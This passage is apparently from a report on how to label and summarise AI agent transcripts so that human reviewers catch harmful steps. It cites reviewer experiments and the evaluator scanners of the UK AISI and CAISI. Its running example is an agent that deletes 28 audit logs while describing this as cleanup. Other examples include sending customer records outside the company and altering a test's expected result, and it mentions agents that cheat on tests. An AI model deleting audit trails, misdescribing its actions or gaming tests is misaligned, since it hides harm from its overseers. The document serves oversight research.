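A label can state the effect first, then add seven words that give a likely reason for the deletions and identify the agent as the source of that reason. This should reduce false alarms, but a plausible reason can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a harmful segment, as in Bono's experiment.

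Putting the effect before the purpose in a label may help reviewers notice it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 developers reviewed code with two planted defects in different files. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, but position made no difference for the other. The order of words in a label may also matter less than the order of files in a review. Even so, putting the effect first would keep it visible when a display cuts off the end of a long label.

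The design needs no extra model call if a program quotes the agent's sentence directly. A single call that reads the whole log and writes both parts would also avoid an extra call, but it would be riskier because the agent's explanation might affect how the model describes the effects. In Setia and colleagues' experiment, a judge that had both the trajectory and access to the environment did much less checking of its own.

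A summary can give reviewers two fields and a flag. One process describes the effects of the agent's actions without seeing its narration, and another summarizes the agent's own account. Code or a third model call then compares the two and flags any disagreement. When they agree, the summary can leave out the flag, so it is no longer than one that attributes the purpose to the agent.

Deciding what counts as disagreement is the hard part. "Cleaned up old files" doesn't contradict the deletion of 28 old audit logs, so a model checking for contradictions might well not flag it. The rule therefore has to cover omissions too. But agents' reports refer to only about one action in eleven, so flagging every unmentioned effect would flag nearly every segment.

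A practical compromise is to flag only irreversible effects that the agent's account doesn't mention. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 0.3% of actions matched their patterns for irreversible commands, so this rule would have produced about three flags per 1,000 actions even if the agents had mentioned none of the effects. The true number could be higher, because the patterns cover forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes but might miss a command that deletes files by age, as in step 7.

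Separate fields for purpose and effect also take more attention to read. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching back and forth, often missing actions as the screen changed. A finished summary doesn't change while someone reads it, so two fields should require less extra attention there.

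### Evidence for effect statements and flags

Hossain and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to comparing these designs. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the user had set. The groups saw different amounts of information:

| Information shown | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
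|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect statement may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two groups was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with either display.

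People made these decisions about single actions before the actions happened, and harmful actions are much rarer in real use. The results still support including specific effects in labels, because people given only a short description approved more than half of the harmful actions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Developers comparing label designs should therefore measure how many harmful segments reviewers find, not just whether they like the labels.

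Reviewers may accept a harmful step even when it is correctly flagged. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, some developers had a monitor that warned them about suspicious code. The warning was correct and clearly visible in 16 sessions, but in 9 of those the developer still accepted the malicious code. If reviewers can dismiss a flag with one click, it may be necessary to make them open the step first.

An earlier warning doesn't seem to keep people alert for long either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that each harmful segment needs its own flag.

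Specific flags are probably more useful than general ones. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers often missed a common, easily detected vulnerability. When the researchers told other developers that the code contained a vulnerability, many of them could identify it. A reviewer can investigate "Audit logs missing from account" much more easily than "Possible disagreement".

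For most segments, the best default seems to be a label that states the effect first and then quotes the agent's stated purpose, because it keeps the run readable with little overhead. The two-field design is worth the extra calls when an agent can destroy or disclose something valuable. These are judgments from indirect evidence, since these experiments didn't test any of the three designs as segment labels.

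### Neutral wording

A labeler that detects deleted audit logs might replace the agent's word "cleanup" with "cover-up", but both words imply a motive, and the log of the agent's actions usually supports neither. The label "Deleted 28 audit-log files" is true whatever the agent intended.

The same approach works for other actions. "Sent customer records to an address outside the company" gives the reviewer the facts needed to decide whether the action was theft, which "Exfiltrated customer data" already implies. "Changed the test's expected result from 4 to 5" avoids the implication in "Fixed the test" that the test was faulty. Similarly, the effect statement in Hossain and colleagues' interface describes an attachment as coming from raw invoice rows and going to the auditor, but leaves the reviewer to judge whether this breaks the user's restriction.

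Verbs of attribution need similar care. "The agent claimed it was cleaning up" hints at dishonesty, while "The agent explained that it was cleaning up" suggests that the explanation is true. Writing "Agent's stated purpose" followed by a quotation avoids both implications.

A neutrally worded label, such as "Deleted 240 files", can still be vague. Facts about recovery, such as "no backup found", also belong in the label if the system has checked them.

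A misleading name may be worse than no name. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which programmers read functions with either the original variable names or single letters. Some of the original names were so misleading that the single letters worked better. If labels have a similar effect, "Steps 5–8" would be safer than "Cleanup", because reviewers would know that they hadn't yet learned what the segment did.

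### Links from labels to steps

Whichever design a developer chooses, a reviewer needs a quick way to check the label. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have worked on this problem for transcripts from agent evaluations. They and other evaluators describe their methods in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's contribution to the guide drew on its experience of using AI tools to find agents that cheated in tests.

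The guide covers scanners, which are programs or language models that search transcripts for a particular pattern, such as an agent refusing a task. Researchers first read some transcripts themselves, then define the pattern, build the scanner and compare its results with human labels. A scanner doesn't name segments, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a segmenter.

Scanners commonly make the mistake of reporting something that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passages, for example by line number, and explain its reasoning before it gives a grade. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK institute built with Meridian Labs, automatically requests an explanation with message citations. In the disk-space run, "Deleted 28 audit-log files" would link to the command in step 7, and the agent's stated purpose would link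 to the message before step 5.

Citations don't reveal omissions. For scanners that report only detected cases, Dubois and colleagues recommend also reviewing a sample of the rest. For segment labels, this would mean opening some segments that look harmless. They also suggest running several detection methods in parallel and manually reviewing any cases where they disagree. Comparing two separately written fields applies the same idea.

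A citation is also limited by what the scanner reads. In its early study of hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute used a scanner that read the agent's comments one at a time and chose from a fixed set of tags. The institute called this rudimentary and suggested that a better scanner could also read tool calls and reasoning. On the disk-space run, the early scanner would have read the agent's sentence about cleaning up old files but not the command that deleted the audit logs, so it could have supported the label "Cleanup" with an accurate citation.
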